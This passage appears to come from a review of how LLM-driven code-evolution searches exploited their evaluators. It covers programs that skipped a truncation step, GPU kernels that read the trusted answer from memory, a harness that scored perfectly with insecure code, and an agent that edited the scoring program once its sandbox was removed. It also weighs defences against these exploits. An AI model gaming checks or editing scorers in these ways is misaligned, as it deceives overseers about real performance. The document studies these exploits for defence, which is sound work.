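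In two of four runs, the best program was supposed to discard 88% of the tokens but scored 95.6, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that they kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens from worst to best and then shortened the list to fit the memory limit. An edit had removed the second step. The evaluator never checked the length of the list, so programs that exceeded the memory limit could still score well.

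With the cut restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. A hand-designed rule scored 69.2, and the best rule from Poudel and colleagues' other searches scored 84.6. They also changed the evaluator to require exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats, and to reject any other list as invalid instead of scoring it.

The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. Comments in the file marked the part that the model was meant to edit, and the code that cut the list was outside it. But OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt didn't mention the markers. By round 1,073 the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7 when discarding 83% of the tokens. By round 1,264 a program without the cut had replaced it as the best, with a score of 95.6. The search did not keep the legitimate program, so an undetected exploit can also make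 the designer lose a good solution.

This exploit was a single deletion, the sort of edit GenProg routinely made, and a fairly small model made it. Unlike the false length, it didn't require any understanding of code.

### Graphics-chip programs that avoided the check

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. The evaluator was meant to check each kernel's output against a trusted version's before rewarding its speed.

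Outside users soon tested some of the published kernels, and one user measured a slowdown of about three times instead of a speed-up. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a fault in the evaluator's memory handling that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The trusted version's output was apparently still in memory, so a kernel could read it instead of doing the calculation. Sakana said that the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks.

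The company addressed the memory fault by tightening its evaluator. Later in 2025, its researchers released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that addresses gaps in the tests by testing kernels under more varied conditions. The accompanying search uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels.

### A perfect score for insecure code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the harness around a coding agent. In each of 30 tasks, the agent had to fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project. The code counted as functional if it passed the project's tests and as secure if it resisted a known attack. With the original harness, the agent's code was both functional and secure in 46.7% of the tasks.

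In one version of the search, the model that edited the harness received the evaluator's raw error messages, and any new harness was accepted if it passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. This version reached 100% for functionality, for security and for both together. Yu and colleagues then read the winning harness's working records and found that the code the harness wrote was not secure.

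The evaluator was well protected. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, the held-out tasks were not in the container, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. The weakness was probably that each task tested security with a known attack, so code could block that attack and still be unsafe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the security would not transfer to new tasks, but they base this on their reading of the records and give no held-out score for this harness. They responded by judging harnesses on tasks that had not been used in the search.

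Yu and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. An earlier method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly produced harnesses built around the kinds of bug in the 30 search tasks. One harness treated every bug as a particular memory error in text-decoding code and tried to repair every program accordingly. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the security score by 20 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on 30 held-out tasks with new kinds of crash. Yu and colleagues' own method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the held-out tasks. It includes a step that looks for details specific to the search tasks and moves them out of the general part of the harness. This step may have helped on the held-out tasks, but other differences between the methods may also have contributed.

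### What the four older defences would have caught

The table groups these exploits by where they occur and gives the likely effect of each defence. Most entries are inferences from how the exploit worked, because the researchers did not compare the defences.

| Exploit | Where it sits | Evolving test cases | Varied conditions | Lexicase selection | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with a false length | Evaluator fault | No | No | No | Only with separate scoring code |
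| Rule that keeps every token | Evaluator fault | No | No | No | Only with a count of the tokens kept |
| Kernels that avoid the check | Evaluator fault | No | Yes, if the memory contents vary | No | Only with separate scoring code |
| Perfect score for insecure code | Probably a test gap | Yes, if new attacks can evolve | Yes, if the attacks vary enough | No | Yes, with new attacks |
| Harness built around a few kinds of bug | Test gap | Yes, if new kinds of bug can evolve | Only if the kinds of bug vary | No | Yes, with new kinds of bug |

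Direct evidence supports two of the held-out entries. New questions did not expose the programs that kept every token, which scored 95.6 on the full benchmark even though the search had used only part of it. The tasks with new kinds of crash did expose the narrow harnesses.

Lexicase selection does badly here because most of the exploits passed every test they were run on. It would probably even preserve a harness that is unusually good at one kind of bug, as it does any specialist.

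None of the main cases involves an omitted objective, but Yu and colleagues' comparisons include a possible example. When they selected harnesses only for functionality, security on held-out tasks with new kinds of bug fell by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. These drops are about one task out of 30 and two out of 28, so they could be due to chance.

### Inspecting candidates before they breed

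Ishibashi and colleagues' inspector read the code of each program that passed evaluation and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Programs it classified as cheats could not become parents. In the table, "history" means the agents could also look up the results of earlier attempts. Each search could use up to 40 million tokens. The last column excludes impossible scores.

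| Model | Inspector | History | Programs per run | Classified as cheats | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
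| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the inspector improved the stronger model's results, but the table does not support this, because simply discarding scores above 3 at the end gave results at least as good. With the stronger model, the searches with an inspector produced about a quarter fewer programs for the same number of tokens, and with the weaker model there were no cheats to remove.

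This task is a poor test of what inspection could contribute, because a simple limit on the score removes the most extreme cheats. The limit would not remove a cheat that reported a score of 2.7, which is better than any known arrangement but below the theoretical limit. Most practical problems have no such limit, and an inspector may be more useful there. The paper gives no figures for missed cheats or for honest programs that the inspector rejected, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the inspector was.

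Yu and colleagues use a language model to check for overfitting. They give it the changes made to a harness, and it estimates the risk, from 0 to 1, that the changes fit only the search tasks. They withhold the failures that prompted the changes because they believe that almost any edit looks reasonable next to the failure it fixes.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Another approach lets the model edit the whole program but overwrites the important settings just before evaluation. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used it in a search for the fastest way to train a small language model to a *validation loss* (error on unseen text) of 3.28. A program could cheat by choosing easier text or redefining the loss, so the evaluator replaced the program's training text, validation text, text length and loss function with its own. It also prevented changes to the rules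 about which parts of the text the model being trained could see.

The search found a program that took 172.7 seconds, down from the record of 175.2. This speedup doesn't measure how many exploits the injection stopped, because the evaluator used injection throughout. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that injection also prevents the search from discovering a better loss function. It protects only the settings that the designer thought to replace.

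Cheng and colleagues also recommend restricting what the model may edit, but the token-saving search shows that marking the limits in a comment is not enough. Poudel and colleagues propose about ten lines of code that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked section, and an extra sentence in the prompt to explain the rule. Yu and colleagues enforce their limits by undoing any change outside the permitted folders. They also check that a new harness keeps all of its parent's self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to get past it.

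Yu and colleagues removed the container and the file protection as a test. The agent immediately edited the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure. This is the clearest evidence that such barriers matter, but it is a single demonstration and doesn't show how often the agent would do this.

Protecting files is not enough when the evaluator accepts a candidate's output without checking it. Programs in AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function, but one still returned a list with a false length. The first programs that kept every token also edited only code they were allowed to edit. A stronger defence is to run the candidate separately and accept only plain numbers or text from it, which the evaluator then counts and checks with its own code. This would have exposed the false length. It could also have stopped the kernels from picking up the trusted output, if they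 and the program that produced it had separate memory.

### Criticising the evaluator before the run

An AlphaEvolve experiment can take several days and thousands of calls to a language model, so checking the evaluator for faults beforehand is worthwhile. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, users first run their starting program and evaluation function in a short test. A language model then compares the set-up with a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team has seen.

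The mathematicians found the critique helpful, but exploits remained common. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Many users started with short runs, watched for exploits, corrected the evaluator and started again, much as experimenters did before these tools existed. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited, and they did not compare users with and without the critique. A list of known exploits is also least likely to help with an exploit that is not on it.

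Better tests can be part of this preparation. Cheng and colleagues searched for a policy to schedule jobs on cheap but unreliable machines, and found that testing on only one pattern of machine availability produced worse policies. Their main search used a varied 30% sample of the recorded patterns, and they then reported results for the full set. Using a varied sample reduces overfitting, but the full set includes that 30%, so it is not a completely independent test.

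### How often exploits occur

These reports are not enough to estimate how often exploits occur. Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as frequent but do not say how many of the 2,300 experiments had one. Poudel and colleagues found exploits in two of four runs, but all four runs lacked the same check. The figures of 7.8% and 16.6% are the shares of programs that one inspector rejected on one task. Many of those programs may have used the same trick, since a cheating program can produce offspring before anyone notices it. Researchers are also more likely to write about a search with a striking exploit than about one without.

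The number of unnoticed exploits is even harder to estimate, because most of the known ones were noticed through an extreme score. A token-saving rule that kept every token matched the theoretical best score. If it had kept 20% of the tokens instead of the permitted 12%, its score might have risen by only a few points, which would have looked like ordinary progress. The insecure harness had a perfect score, and the speed of the fastest kernels made outsiders curious.

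Planting known exploits helps estimate how many an inspector misses. If it catches 60% of the planted exploits and 30 real ones, there are probably about 50 real ones in total, assuming that the planted ones are as hard to find. Yu and colleagues designed such a study for their overfitting judge. They insert 11 kinds of overfitting into five real harnesses, from a list of task names to a habit that suits only the search tasks. To measure false alarms, they also add four harmless changes that look suspicious. They describe the design but don't report detection rates. The researchers could also plant only examples they could think of, whereas the mathematician apparently had not foreseen the false length.
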